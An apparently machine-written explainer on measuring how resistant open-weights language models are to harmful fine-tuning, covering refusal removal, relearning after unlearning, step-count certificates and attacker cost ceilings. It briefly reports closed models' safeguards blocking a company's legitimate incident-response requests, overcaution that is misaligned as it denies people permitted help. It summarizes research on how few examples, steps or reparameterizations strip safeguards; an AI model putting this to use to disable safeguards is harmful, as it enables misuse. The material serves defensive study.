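# Measuring fine-tuning resistance by the attacker's cost: optimization steps, data and compute

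## Open weights, fine-tuning and how safeguards are lost

Fine-tuning resistance is the degree to which a trained AI model withstands further training for uses its developer wanted to prevent. It mostly concerns open-weights models, which are large language models whose parameters the developer has published, so that anyone can run and alter them. Developers train these models to refuse dangerous requests, and some also try to remove dangerous knowledge before release. Anyone with the parameters can reverse both by training the model further. Since the developer cannot stop that training, researchers measure how much an attacker needs, in optimization steps, data or computing time. No safeguard can force an attacker to use more resources than it would take to get the same capability elsewhere.

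### What a release hands over

A language model consists of a fairly short program and a very long list of numbers, usually billions of them, called weights or parameters. Training sets these numbers, and nearly everything the model can do depends on them. If a company keeps the weights on its own servers and sells only the model's answers, it can screen requests, close abusers' accounts and replace the model with a corrected version overnight. Once it publishes the weights, it cannot do any of this for the copies people download.

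Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint document of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, write that a developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but can never withdraw them. Other people keep their copies, and a repaired version reaches only the users who choose to install it. Whoever runs the model can also leave out the separate programs that filter prompts and answers, so the only safeguards left are those the developer trained into the weights. Bengio and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, judge that these too are far easier to remove from an open model than from a closed one.

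Most people who download a model never retrain it. Tse and colleagues sort the possible actors into four tiers: ordinary users with off-the-shelf tools, skilled developers with one machine, professional engineering teams, and organisations with resources like the model developer's own. If one capable team removes the safeguards and republishes the model, ordinary users can download the altered version as easily as the original. The relevant measure is therefore the effort required of the most capable party willing to share, which has to do the work only once. The largest open models have some natural protection because even running them, let alone fine-tuning them, takes substantial hardware and expertise.

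People fine-tune open models for languages that commercial developers neglect and for specialised professional work, often on data that must stay within their organisation. Making weights that nobody could usefully retrain would remove much of the reason for publishing them. A useful defence therefore has to slow harmful training and leave harmless training alone, and doing both is hard.

The developer can therefore apply controls only before publishing the weights. In 2026, Z.AI gave vetted security partners first access to its GLM-5.3 model, then opened it more widely through its own servers, and released the full weights only after safety evaluations. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists pre-release testing for worst-case misuse, including deliberate retraining for harm, among its priorities.

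### What one training step does

A language model takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Fine-tuning means further training of such a model on a smaller, chosen dataset, in which each example typically pairs a prompt with the response the trainer would like to see. The *loss* measures how badly the model predicts those responses. For a prompt x and a target response a, it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model, with weights θ, gives to the response:

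L(θ) = −log p(a | x; θ)

A target token adds about 4.6 to the loss if the model gives it a probability of 1%, about 0.7 at 50%, and nothing at 100%.

The *gradient* of the loss is a list with one entry per weight, each entry giving the rate at which the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. A training step moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

θ_new = θ_old − η × gradient

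Here η is the *learning rate*. The loss hardly falls when η is very small. A very large η makes the step overshoot, and repeated overshooting can wreck the model.

Trainers usually average the gradient over a *batch* of examples rather than the whole dataset, take a step, and go on to the next batch. One pass through the dataset is an *epoch*, so a thousand examples in batches of ten make a hundred steps per epoch. The *optimizer* is the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. The formula above is gradient descent, the simplest optimizer. Most language-model training uses Adam or its variant AdamW, which keep running averages of each weight's past gradients and of their squares. They use these averages to rescale each weight's change, so that weights with persistently small gradients still change appreciably.

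The number of steps that training needs to reach a given loss, called the hitting time, depends on both the model and the training settings, so a defence can look strong at one learning rate and fail at another. In *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks*, Rosati and colleagues (2024) therefore ask defenders to test the whole range of learning rates, from one too low for any learning to one high enough to ruin the model.

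An attacker also chooses which weights to train. Full fine-tuning updates all of them, while low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on. Most of a language model's weights are in large matrices, and LoRA replaces a chosen matrix W with W + BA, where B and A are thin matrices. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million numbers. If B and A each have a shorter side of 16, together they hold about 131,000, less than one percent as many. The optimizer keeps running averages only for the numbers being trained, so LoRA uses less memory and modest hardware is often enough. LoRA reduces the resources needed for each step, but not necessarily the number of steps.

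### Undoing refusals

An attacker may fine-tune a model to make it comply with requests that safety training taught it to refuse, or to teach it knowledge or skills that it never had or that the developer removed. Rosati and colleagues count both as harmful fine-tuning, but there is good reason to expect them to require different amounts of training, data and compute. Undoing a refusal only changes when the model uses what it already has. To teach a capability, the attacker must already have the relevant information and train it into the weights.

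To measure how readily a model obeys harmful requests, researchers give it a fixed set of them and have a classifier or a second language model grade the replies. Many experiments on fine-tuning defences use BeaverTails, a public collection of questions and answers labelled for harm and sorted by type, such as animal abuse or criminal activity. Depending on the paper, the harmfulness score is the share of replies marked harmful or the average rating. Scores from different graders are not on the same scale, so readers should compare them only within one experiment.

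Qi, Zeng and colleagues drew wide attention to the problem with *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023). They fine-tuned Meta's open-weights Llama-2-7b-Chat and OpenAI's closed GPT-3.5 Turbo, which customers could fine-tune through a paid service, on small sets of harmful requests paired with compliant answers. They then tested the models on 330 other harmful instructions in 11 categories, had GPT-4 rate each reply from 1 to 5, and counted the share that got the worst rating. Ten training examples raised that share from 1.8% to 88.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, for less than $0.20. For Llama-2, ten examples raised it from 0.3% to 50.0% and fifty raised it to 80.3%; a hundred did no better than fifty. The ten examples fitted into one batch, so five epochs took only five gradient steps. Safety training had used thousands or even millions of data points, and Qi and colleagues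 inferred from this contrast that it had made only surface-level changes to the models.

Fine-tuning also weakened safeguards without an attacker. One epoch on Alpaca, an ordinary dataset of harmless instructions, raised the harmfulness rate from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2.

Both models are old by now, but evidence from 2026 suggests that safety training has not become harder to undo. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran nine kinds of attack on 21 open-weights models, five of which carried published defences against attacks on their safeguards. They searched over training settings for every pairing of model and attack, and graded replies with StrongREJECT, a scale from 0 to 1 that gives higher scores to specific and convincing compliance. All 21 models scored above 0.74 under their worst attack. Full fine-tuning averaged 0.82,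 and LoRA, which trains a small add-on and takes less compute, averaged 0.81. Most of the models had 8 billion parameters or fewer, but a preliminary run on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model reached 0.93, against 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter version. The paper did not test the largest open models of 2026, but its results give no sign that larger models are more resistant.

Hossain and colleagues counted an attack only if the model's score on a test of general ability fell by no more than a tenth, a condition that any harmfulness score needs. When they dropped the condition, one model's score on that test fell from 59% to 18%, yet the model still scored as harmful. Such a model complies with harmful requests but can give little useful help.

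*RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a LoRA adapter on ten harmful examples raised the success rate of harmful requests above 70% on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and to between 72% and 79% on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

Counting optimization steps may not be the right measure for defences that preserve refusals under fine-tuning but leave the underlying knowledge in the model. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) examines such defences and finds that attacks that compute no gradients, and so take no training steps, could still extract that knowledge. The paper also proposes a form of safety training that anticipates one of these attacks and reduces its success. But where the knowledge remains, a guarantee of ten thousand training steps may not protect against an attacker who can extract it without fine-tuning.

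### Restoring what the developer removed

That weakness is the argument for removing the knowledge itself. To tell whether this has worked, researchers need a test of hazardous knowledge that is safe to publish. The one in general use is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which Li, Pan and colleagues introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024). It consists of four-option multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. The questions cover precursors to the dangerous material and closely related topics, and experts removed anything they judged sensitive. Later sections mostly use the biology part, WMDP-Bio, which had 1,520 questions in the 2024 paper and has about 1,270 in the version that *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) describes.

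Random guessing scores 25%. A model that knows a fraction k of the answers and guesses evenly on the rest scores 25 + 75k percent, so a score of 40% corresponds to knowing about one answer in five. Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help someone build a weapon, whereas a model with a high score may still be unable to combine facts into a plan. To check whether the public questions are a good proxy for more sensitive knowledge, they also tested models on 122 biology questions that they had withheld as too sensitive to publish. The models scored about the same on both sets, before and after knowledge removal. Multiple-choice questions still don't measure abilities that appear only in long practical tasks.

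The companion measure is MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, used as a proxy for general ability. A developer wants the model's WMDP-Bio score to fall to 25% and its MMLU score to stay the same.

*Unlearning* is the attempt to get there by altering a finished model. The developer supplies a forget set, which represents the knowledge to remove, and a retain set, which represents what should stay. The method of Li and colleagues, CUT, trains on a sum of two losses. One pushes the model's internal activations on hazardous text towards those of a novice. The other holds its activations on ordinary text close to the original model's, and a constant α sets the balance:

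L = L_forget + α × L_retain

On Zephyr-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, CUT lowered accuracy on WMDP-Bio from 65.5% to 29.3%. By the formula above, the share of questions answered correctly without guessing fell from about 54% to about 6%. Overall accuracy on MMLU fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%, but on its virology questions, which are close to the material CUT targets, accuracy fell from 52.4% to 22.9%.

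In tests by Li and colleagues, the unlearning method CUT resisted attacks that left the model's weights unchanged. Simple classifiers trained on the model's internal activations to recover the removed knowledge did little better than chance. An automated search for prompts that unlock forbidden answers succeeded on the original 34-billion-parameter model in under 50 steps, but produced only gibberish from the unlearned version after 2,500 steps and more than seven hours on a graphics processor. When they fine-tuned an unlearned model on cybersecurity text, however, its score on the cybersecurity part of the benchmark recovered. They designed CUT for models that a company runs on its own servers, and wrote that it does not prevent this relearning in open-weight models.

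Researchers call such recovery *relearning*, meaning fine-tuning that restores knowledge or behaviour a developer had removed. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) recovered most of the hazardous capabilities from models treated with RMU, then a leading unlearning method, by fine-tuning on ten examples unrelated to the hazard. Those examples cannot have supplied the missing facts, so the facts must have stayed in the weights, and the unlearning had mostly blocked access to them. *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* (2025) draws the same inference about unlearning methods that modify weights in general.

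Other experiments vary how much data the attacker supplies. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024), Hu, Fu and colleagues took a model that had unlearned the Harry Potter books and tried to make it produce Hermione Granger's name again by fine-tuning it on text that described characters close to her but never gave her name. In *Erase or Hide?* (2025), a model had dropped to 0% accuracy on the facts it was supposed to forget. Training it on 10% or 30% of those facts brought back a substantial part of the rest, and training on harmless data also brought back some of the forgotten facts in most of the unlearned models.

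Results from the newest methods need more careful interpretation. *BLADE* (2026) tests the unlearning method of the same name and a rival on questions about fictitious people, and both become less effective after a single epoch of relearning. But the relearning data was the forget set itself. Training on those facts would teach them to any model, even one that had never seen them, so the decline alone cannot show that the knowledge had survived unlearning.

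*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) includes a comparison that would show whether unlearning removed knowledge from a model or only hid it. A second model, trained from the start without the forgotten material, goes through the same fine-tuning as the unlearned model. If only the unlearned model recovers the knowledge, it was hidden. If both models need the same amount of training and data to learn it, the knowledge was removed, and the attacker had to teach it from scratch.

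## Why protection cannot be absolute

Developers can make harmful fine-tuning harder, but not impossible. An attacker who has the weights decides how to train them. If that training fails, the attacker can get an equivalent model by training one from scratch or by *distillation*, which means training a new model to imitate the outputs of an existing one. Each route takes a finite amount of data and compute, so the attacker never needs more than the least demanding route requires. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that enough fine-tuning on enough data undoes any safeguard, so developers can only hope to make harmful retraining onerous.

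Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues (2026), in *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation*, write the attacker's cost as a minimum over every strategy A that the attacker could carry out:

C(capability) = min C(A)

Resistance is measured by the lowest cost among the attacker's possible strategies, and one of those strategies is to train a new model from scratch. Protection therefore cannot raise the attacker's cost above the cost of training from scratch.

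### Weights that run only with a key

Casper and colleagues review several proposals that keep attackers from getting the usable weights. Hardware locking makes a model run only on certified secure chips. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate on encrypted numbers without decrypting them, so a developer could publish an encrypted model and remain the only party able to encrypt inputs for it. In split deployment, the developer publishes most of the network and keeps some layers on its own servers.

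Hardware locking needs specialised chips that smaller developers may not be able to afford. Current homomorphic encryption can handle models with tens of millions of parameters, but even a small language model has billions. Split deployment requires communication with the server for every token, and attackers can easily reconstruct the hidden part when it is small. Researchers do not yet know how much harder reconstruction becomes as the hidden part grows.

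*Beyond the Binary* (2026), a policy paper on open-weight models, suggests that methods like Deep-Lock might encrypt the parameters so that only people with the key can modify them, though it describes such methods as early-stage. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* had already cited Deep-Lock as a possible route to strong resistance, which no number of training steps can overcome. This kind of encryption controls who can run the model, but on ordinary hardware anyone who can run it can also copy the decrypted weights and train the copy, because a program needs those weights in memory to compute with them.

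To let users run a model but not train it, a developer needs either chips that the user does not control or computation on encrypted data. Casper and colleagues note that neither is an open-weights release in the traditional sense, because users cannot independently run the full model. They treat both as possible stages on the way to a full release. Even if these methods prevented all training of the model, users could still see its outputs and use them to train another model by distillation.

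### A model that one attack can never train

The attacker's freedom to choose the training matters too, because a developer can build a model that one fixed attack never changes. Take a model with two weights, a and b, that turns an input x into a·b·x. The attacker wants it to return x itself, which requires ab = 1. On the single training example x = 1, the loss and its gradient are:

L = ½(ab − 1)²

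∂L/∂a = (ab − 1)b

∂L/∂b = (ab − 1)a

If the developer releases the model with a = b = 0, both entries of the gradient are zero, so gradient descent changes nothing and the loss is still ½ after a million steps. More data does not help, because every example's gradient for a contains the factor b, and its gradient for b contains the factor a. A larger learning rate does not help either, because the update is still zero. Adam also fails, because its running averages stay at zero when every gradient is zero.

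*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) defines the hitting time as infinite if an attack never reaches its target loss. It calls a proved lower bound on the hitting time a certificate. A certificate is *attack-relative* if it covers one training procedure and *robust* if it covers every procedure in a stated family. The released model has an infinite attack-relative certificate against plain gradient descent.

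That certificate fails once the family includes attackers who first move the weights slightly. If a and b both start at 0.001 and the learning rate is 0.1, each step multiplies them by about 1.1 while they are small, and the product ab has passed 0.9 after 83 steps. Because the growth is exponential, starting from one millionth takes only about 72 more steps, or about 155 in total. Gradient descent shrinks the weights back to zero only if the push makes a exactly equal to −b, which a random push will practically never do. The origin is a *saddle point*, where the gradient is zero but the loss falls in some directions and rises in others.

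The developer could slow escape by using three weights, so that the model computes a·b·c·x. Escape from 0.001 then takes roughly 10,000 steps at the same learning rate. But the attacker chooses the size of the push, and escape from 0.1 takes only about 100 steps.

An attacker can also avoid the push by replacing the product a·b with a single weight w, set to zero, which leaves every output unchanged. The gradient for w is −1, so one step with a learning rate of 1 reaches the target exactly. If the attack family allows this change, no robust certificate can guarantee more than one step.

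*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) considers whether a developer could trap an attacker's training by releasing a full-sized model at a bad local minimum, a point with high loss from which every small move raises the loss further. The paper cites theoretical work suggesting that such points are rare in deep networks and may not always exist, and that finding one is computationally intractable even when one exists. Training methods that add random noise at each step can escape such a point anyway. The model would also have to do its ordinary work at that point, unlike the a·b·x model, which always returns zero.

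### The cost ceiling

The price of getting the same capability without the protected weights is the *cost ceiling*. The attacker first needs a comparable unprotected model, and then has to adapt it to the harmful use:

ceiling = min(C_pretrain, C_distill, C_substitute) + C_adapt

C_adapt is the cost of ordinary fine-tuning, including finding the data. The other terms are the costs of training a model from scratch, distilling one, and using an existing open model.

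Training from scratch takes a large collection of text, many chips and a skilled team, so very few attackers could do it. Papers on defences usually exclude those few. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* leaves them to compute governance, meaning controls on access to large amounts of computing power, and Rosati, Zeng and colleagues exclude anyone with the budget to pretrain or distill. Sakamoto and colleagues make the same assumption and state that no defence can withstand an attacker with that budget. This is a sensible way to limit a research problem, but it also means that a proof of resistance beyond the ceiling would have no practical value, since a rational attacker would take another route before reaching it.

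Distillation costs about as much as pretraining, according to Sakamoto and colleagues, but it works on any model whose outputs the attacker can see. Changing the weights cannot prevent it as long as the model still gives useful answers. In July 2026 the White House stepped up its accusations that Chinese companies had improperly distilled other firms' models, according to *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に 「最高性能のオープンモデルはほぼ中国発」の理由*, an article in the Japanese trade publication @IT about an analysis by the research firm RedMonk.

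However, a distilled copy can contain only what the outputs reveal. If the developer removed hazardous knowledge before release, the attacker gets a generally capable model but still has to find that knowledge and teach it to the model. C_adapt may then be the larger part of the attacker's total cost.

An attacker's cheapest option is usually to switch to another open model. Suppose a safeguard forces an attacker to spend a million dollars fine-tuning one model, while a comparable model with ordinary refusal training is free to download. The attacker will choose the second model and remove its refusals, so the safeguard will prevent almost no misuse even if it works as designed. Qi and colleagues removed a model's refusals with a handful of examples, and Casper and colleagues estimate that even thousands of fine-tuning steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

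How much a safeguard protects the public therefore depends partly on what other developers release. Tse and colleagues account for this with *marginal risk*, the risk a release adds to what people can already do with existing tools. If a model only repeats capabilities that are easy to get elsewhere, its marginal risk is minimal. They ask for the most intensive checks on open models that exceed the closed frontier and lighter checks on models well below it. They also report that most current evaluations do not systematically compare models with the available alternatives. Without that comparison, nobody can tell how much protection a safeguard could provide.

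### How quickly the ceiling falls

Any gap between a protected model and its substitutes is temporary. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that open models trail the best closed ones by 6 to 12 months. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) put the lag at less than a year and described it as shrinking. RedMonk's analysts used the closed models of November 2025 as one marker of a practical "good enough" level and judged that open models reached it by April 2026, or July at the latest, a delay of five to eight months.

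On cybersecurity, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry), a data note from the research institute Epoch AI, found that the best open model, GLM-5.3, scored as well as the closed frontier had 6 to 7 months earlier. In the most recent estimate, on 3 December 2026, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

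These estimates use different tests, so they cannot be read as a single trend, and a general benchmark score is only indirect evidence about a dangerous capability. Still, they all put the delay at a year or less. If a company published a hardened version of a frontier model today, an attacker who could wait that long might download an unhardened equivalent instead.

The delay can be shorter still for a model that is among the best open ones, because its rivals are also open. If Kimi K3.1 Pro were perfectly protected, an attacker who switched to Ergo would lose about 84 days of progress by Raschka's measure. PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reports that Moonshot and the French company Mistral released the weights of new leading models in the same week.

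Falling training costs also lower the ceiling, because better chips and methods let developers reach a given level of ability for less money. If training a model costs $100 million today and the price of matching it halves every year, that price falls to $10 million after about 3.3 years and to $1 million after about 6.6. Protection that cost $10 million to break would therefore stop mattering after about 3.3 years, even if no competitor released a model. This decline is gradual, whereas a new open model can lower the ceiling to a few hundred dollars in a day.

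A developer cannot strengthen the safeguard on an open model after release, because the old weights stay in circulation. A guarantee about the model is therefore most useful on the day of release. To judge whether its safeguard will last long enough, a company needs to forecast its competitors' releases as well as measure its own model.

### The comparison with cryptography

The security of encryption also depends on how much work an attacker must do. Anyone could break a 128-bit cipher by trying every key, but there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ keys. A machine testing a billion billion keys per second would need about five trillion years, on average, to find the right one. A user with the key can decrypt a message in a fraction of a second.

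Sakamoto and colleagues borrow Kerckhoffs's principle from cryptography, which requires a defence to hold even when the attacker knows exactly how it works. Cryptographers can meet that standard because the key stays secret. The developer of an open model can keep much less secret, since they have to release everything needed to run it. They might withhold some choices made while building the defence, but the attacker still has a working model to study and copy.

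The larger difference from cryptography is in the ratio of the attacker's costs to the defender's. Each bit a cryptographer adds to a key doubles the attacker's work while barely affecting the user, and the cryptographer can add as many bits as needed. The developer of an open model paid to pretrain it, and at worst the attacker has to pay to pretrain an equivalent model, probably for less. The attacker therefore has to spend at most about as much as the developer spent in total. No protection method can raise this limit, because the attacker can always pretrain a model instead of breaking the protection.

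Existing safeguards fall far short of even this modest ceiling. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered text on dangerous biology out of the training data and reported resistance to up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens, one of the strongest results so far. The models had been trained on 550 billion tokens, about 1,800 times as many as the attack used. Rosati and colleagues, in their paper on information content, have since disputed how much of that resistance came from the filtering.

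Nobody has proved that standard ciphers or safeguards for open weights are hard to break. People trust the ciphers because skilled attackers have tried for decades and failed, but the safeguards have a much weaker record. Casper and colleagues observe that papers proposing defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, while the best defences tested by outside teams have lasted only several hundred fine-tuning steps.

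### What a finite barrier is worth

A barrier that eventually fails can still be useful if it excludes most attackers or gives others time to prepare. Casper and colleagues point out that OpenAI could withdraw a harmful update to GPT-4o in April 2025 but could not have done the same with its open model gpt-oss-120b, which had more than 3 million downloads a month. People have already published thousands of open text models fine-tuned to disable safeguards, and altered open image models have become the most common tools for producing synthetic child sexual abuse material.

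A barrier of tens of dollars probably would not have changed any of this. A barrier of a hundred thousand dollars would stop most individuals, but only until someone who could afford it published an unlocked copy. Casper and colleagues say it is not yet clear whether developers can make models resistant enough to impose a meaningful barrier, or whether the difficulty of getting the right training data would hold back attackers who have enough computing power.

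Restrictions can also hurt defenders. When attackers broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face in 2026, the company asked closed frontier models for help, but the models' safeguards blocked its requests, @IT reports. It used an open GLM model instead. A safeguard that stopped such work would hurt defenders even if no attacker ever tested it.

Because of this uncertainty, Tse and colleagues would judge an open model by the most dangerous capability that a well-resourced actor could extract through fine-tuning, and would treat it as crossing a risk threshold at a lower level of released capability than a closed model. To apply this rule, developers have to attack their own models before release. Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weights model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported such fine-tuning tests before publishing the weights.

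## Counting the attacker's cost in steps, data and compute

Researchers measure fine-tuning attacks in tokens, steps, compute or effort, and the same attack can look large in one unit and trivial in another. Casper and colleagues list this variety of units among the unsolved problems of testing open models. A claim such as "resists 10,000 steps of fine-tuning" therefore means little unless the reader knows which attacks it covers and how much money, time and data the steps require.

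### Hitting time and certificates

Rosati and colleagues, in their paper on information content, define the cost in steps. An attack A is a choice of which weights to train, an optimizer, a rule for setting the learning rate and a way of drawing batches from the attacker's dataset. Let θ be the released weights and θ_t the weights after t steps. The hitting time for a target loss ε is then:

τ(θ; A) = the smallest t for which E[L(θ_t)] ≤ ε

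E stands for the average over the attack's random choices, such as the order in which it draws examples. A single run may finish sooner than average, and an attacker can start several runs and keep the best one.

A certificate is a number B, calculated from something the developer can measure at release, together with a proof that

B ≤ τ(θ; A) for every attack A in the family

For an attack-relative certificate, the family has only one member. A model that starts above the target loss always needs at least one step, so a certificate is informative only if B is greater than one. Rosati and colleagues also allow the definition to exclude attacks that damage the model's useful abilities beyond a fixed tolerance, as Hossain and colleagues did in their tests.

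### A model with one weight

One of their examples is a single-weight model like the one in the previous section, which turns an input x into a·x. The attacker again wants it to return x, and the developer releases it with a = 0. Since x is always 1 or −1, the loss is the same on every example:

L(a) = ½(a − 1)²

The gradient is a − 1. One step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the distance between a and 1 by 1 − η, so the loss starts at 0.5 and is ½(1 − η)^(2t) after t steps. Suppose the attacker's target is a loss of 0.005, which requires the distance to fall to a tenth of its starting value.

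| Learning rate η | Effect of each step on the distance from 1 | Steps to reach a loss of 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | shrinks by 0.1% | 2,302 |
| 0.01 | shrinks by 1% | 230 |
| 0.1 | shrinks by 10% | 22 |
| 1.0 | vanishes | 1 |
| 1.9 | overshoots, leaving 90% on the other side | 22 |
| 2.0 | overshoots to the same distance on the other side | never |

Every row uses the same model, data and target, so a step count can't be interpreted unless the attack family is stated. The target also matters, though less. Loosening it from 0.005 to 0.05 cuts the steps needed at a learning rate of 0.01 from 230 to 115.

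Once the family of attacks is specified, it is possible to prove a lower bound on the number of steps. One such family is all gradient descent attacks whose learning rate never exceeds 0.01, including those that change the rate from step to step. Each step shrinks the distance by at most 1%, so after 229 steps at least 0.99²²⁹ of it remains, which is slightly more than a tenth. Every attack in this family therefore needs at least 230 steps to reduce the distance to a tenth, and this bound is a robust certificate.

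The learning-rate limit of 0.01 fails once the attacker can rewrite the model. Suppose the attacker replaces a with 10b and trains b instead. The outputs stay the same, but the gradient for b is ten times larger, and each change in b changes a by ten times as much. One step then changes a by 100 times as much, so an attacker who respects the limit finishes in a single step. Rosati and colleagues demonstrated the same relationship on a 160-million-parameter language model with its main weights frozen and a small trainable part on top. Scaling the input to the trainable part by s had exactly the same effect as multiplying the learning rate by s². The developer can leave such changes out of the attack family, but cannot stop an attacker who holds the weights from making them.

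### Upper limits and lower limits

Convergence theorems put an upper bound on the number of steps gradient descent needs, under stated conditions, to bring the loss to a target, so people who train models can know that training will finish. A defender needs a lower bound, a proof that every attack in the family takes at least a certain number of steps.

Rosati and colleagues prove a theorem of the usual, convergent kind and point out that it limits the attack's time from above, so it cannot serve as a certificate of resistance. It assumes that the loss stays steep wherever it is still high, with a constant μ measuring how steep, and that the learning rate is not too large. Then the number of steps is at most

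T = log(Δ₀ / δ) / (−log(1 − ημ)), rounded up

Here Δ₀ is how far the loss starts above its minimum, and δ is how far above the minimum the attacker is willing to stop. The one-weight model satisfies the conditions with μ = 1. At a learning rate of 0.01, the formula gives 459 steps, but the attack takes 230. At 0.1, it gives 44 steps, but the attack takes 22. Treating 459 steps as guaranteed resistance would overstate the attacker's work by a factor of two even in this one-weight model, and the error could be far larger in a complicated one.

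A defence can raise T without slowing any attack. Suppose a developer alters a model so that T goes from 459 to 45,900. The theorem's upper bound for gradient descent is now 45,900 steps, but gradient descent may still take 230, and a different optimizer may take fewer.

A lower limit on the number of steps an attacker needs requires a cap on how much each step can reduce the loss. If no step of any permitted attack can reduce the loss by more than 0.0001, then getting from 0.5 to 0.005 takes at least 4,950 steps. The cap has to hold at every set of weights the attacker could pass through, because training changes how strongly the model responds to further training, so measuring the released weights alone is not enough. According to Rosati and colleagues, a proof might draw on limits on step size, control over how far the model departs from simple linear behaviour, and control over how its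 sensitivity to weight changes evolves during the attack.

If one attack succeeds in 300 steps, the hitting time for any family of attacks that contains it is at most 300. An attack that fails after 10,000 steps shows only that this particular attack needs more than 10,000, and other attacks in the family may need fewer.

### What a step is worth

The attacker decides how much text goes into each step, and the amount can vary widely. In the *Deep Ignorance* experiments of O'Brien and colleagues, filtered models withstood 10,000 steps of fine-tuning at about 30,000 tokens per step, whereas each pretraining step used about 4.2 million. Pretraining took roughly 131,000 steps, so the attack amounted to 7.6% of pretraining by step count but less than 0.06% by tokens. At the pretraining batch size, the whole attack would take 73 steps.

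Those 73 large-batch steps would probably teach the model less than 10,000 small-batch ones. A larger batch gives a more accurate gradient by averaging out the differences between examples, but once the gradient is accurate, more examples add nothing. In the one-weight model every example gives the same gradient, so a batch of a million examples takes as many steps as a batch of one. An attacker can use larger batches to take fewer steps only up to a point that depends on the data and the model, and a published step count is incomplete without the batch size.

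Unlike other units, step counts reflect the minimum time an attack takes. Each step starts from the weights the previous one produced, so an attacker cannot run the steps of a single attack in parallel. Even with unlimited hardware, an attack that required a million steps at a tenth of a second each would take about 28 hours, which would deter very few people.

The number of steps is also the easiest setting for the attacker to change. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Few Steps Further* that the developer commits to a defence before release, whereas the attacker decides how long to train after seeing the released model. They applied six published defences to four open models and let the same attack run for longer. All 72 runs ended with a more harmful model than the one released, although in some runs the model also lost general ability. They quote a rule of thumb from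 earlier research on attacks against image classifiers and similar systems, that few realistic attackers can run 100 iterations but not 1,000. A fine-tuning defence should be tested against at least ten times as many steps as in its original test before anyone calls it durable.

### Examples and tokens

Papers often give the size of an attack in tokens without separating the tokens processed in training from the distinct tokens in the dataset. The tokens processed determine how much compute the attack uses, and the distinct tokens determine how much material the attacker had to find. O'Brien and colleagues trained on 305 million tokens in two passes over about 24,000 scientific papers, so the attacker needed about 150 million distinct tokens, or roughly 6,200 per paper.

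An attacker can stretch a small dataset by repeating it, but this takes more compute and risks the model memorising the examples without learning anything general. The attacker can also have another language model rewrite the material. O'Brien and colleagues used this method defensively, to create training examples for the classifier that filtered their pretraining data. An open model with 8 billion parameters rewrote 15,231 papers as lectures, exams and articles, producing 45,801 additional documents. Such rewriting varies the wording and format, but the only facts it can add are those the rewriting model learned in its own training.

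Casper and colleagues cite a series of studies in which the contents of the fine-tuning set strongly affected whether an attack worked. Two datasets of equal length can therefore help an attacker by very different amounts, so a guarantee stated in tokens would have to hold for the best dataset the attacker could obtain.

### Computing time and memory

A GPU-hour is one hour's use of one graphics processor, the kind of chip used to train nearly all language models. Sakamoto and colleagues measure an attack in GPU-hours because that is what the attacker pays for, so their locking factor is a ratio of GPU-hours rather than steps.

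The number of arithmetic operations links tokens to GPU-hours. To process one token, a model performs roughly one multiplication and one addition per weight, and computing the gradient takes about twice as much work again. Training therefore takes about six operations per weight per token:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

An attacker also needs enough memory to train the model. A model with 6.9 billion parameters, stored as 16-bit numbers, occupies 13.8 gigabytes, and running it takes little more. Training all of it with Adam also requires a gradient and two running averages for every weight, which brings the total to about 55 gigabytes at the same precision. The chip must also hold the intermediate results of the forward calculation until the backward calculation has used them. An attacker's machine may therefore be able to run a model but not train it this way.

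Attackers can usually get past the threshold by taking more time. They can discard the intermediate results and recompute them when needed, which raises the work from six operations per weight and token to eight. O'Brien and colleagues did this in their pretraining and measured 8.32. An attacker can also process a batch in small pieces and add up the gradients, shorten the text sequences, or spread the model over several chips. LoRA saves memory too, but it still passes every token forward and backward through the whole network.

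Fine-tuning on more GPUs in parallel takes less time but costs roughly the same. Thirty-four GPU-hours can mean one GPU running for about a day and a half or 34 GPUs running for about an hour, with some loss of efficiency because the GPUs have to exchange data.

### Searching, preparing and knowing how

Published figures for an attack usually describe the successful run. Sakamoto and colleagues insist that an attack strategy must be one a person could carry out without an oracle that supplies the right settings. If the attacker has to try several learning rates and batch sizes, the cost includes every trial.

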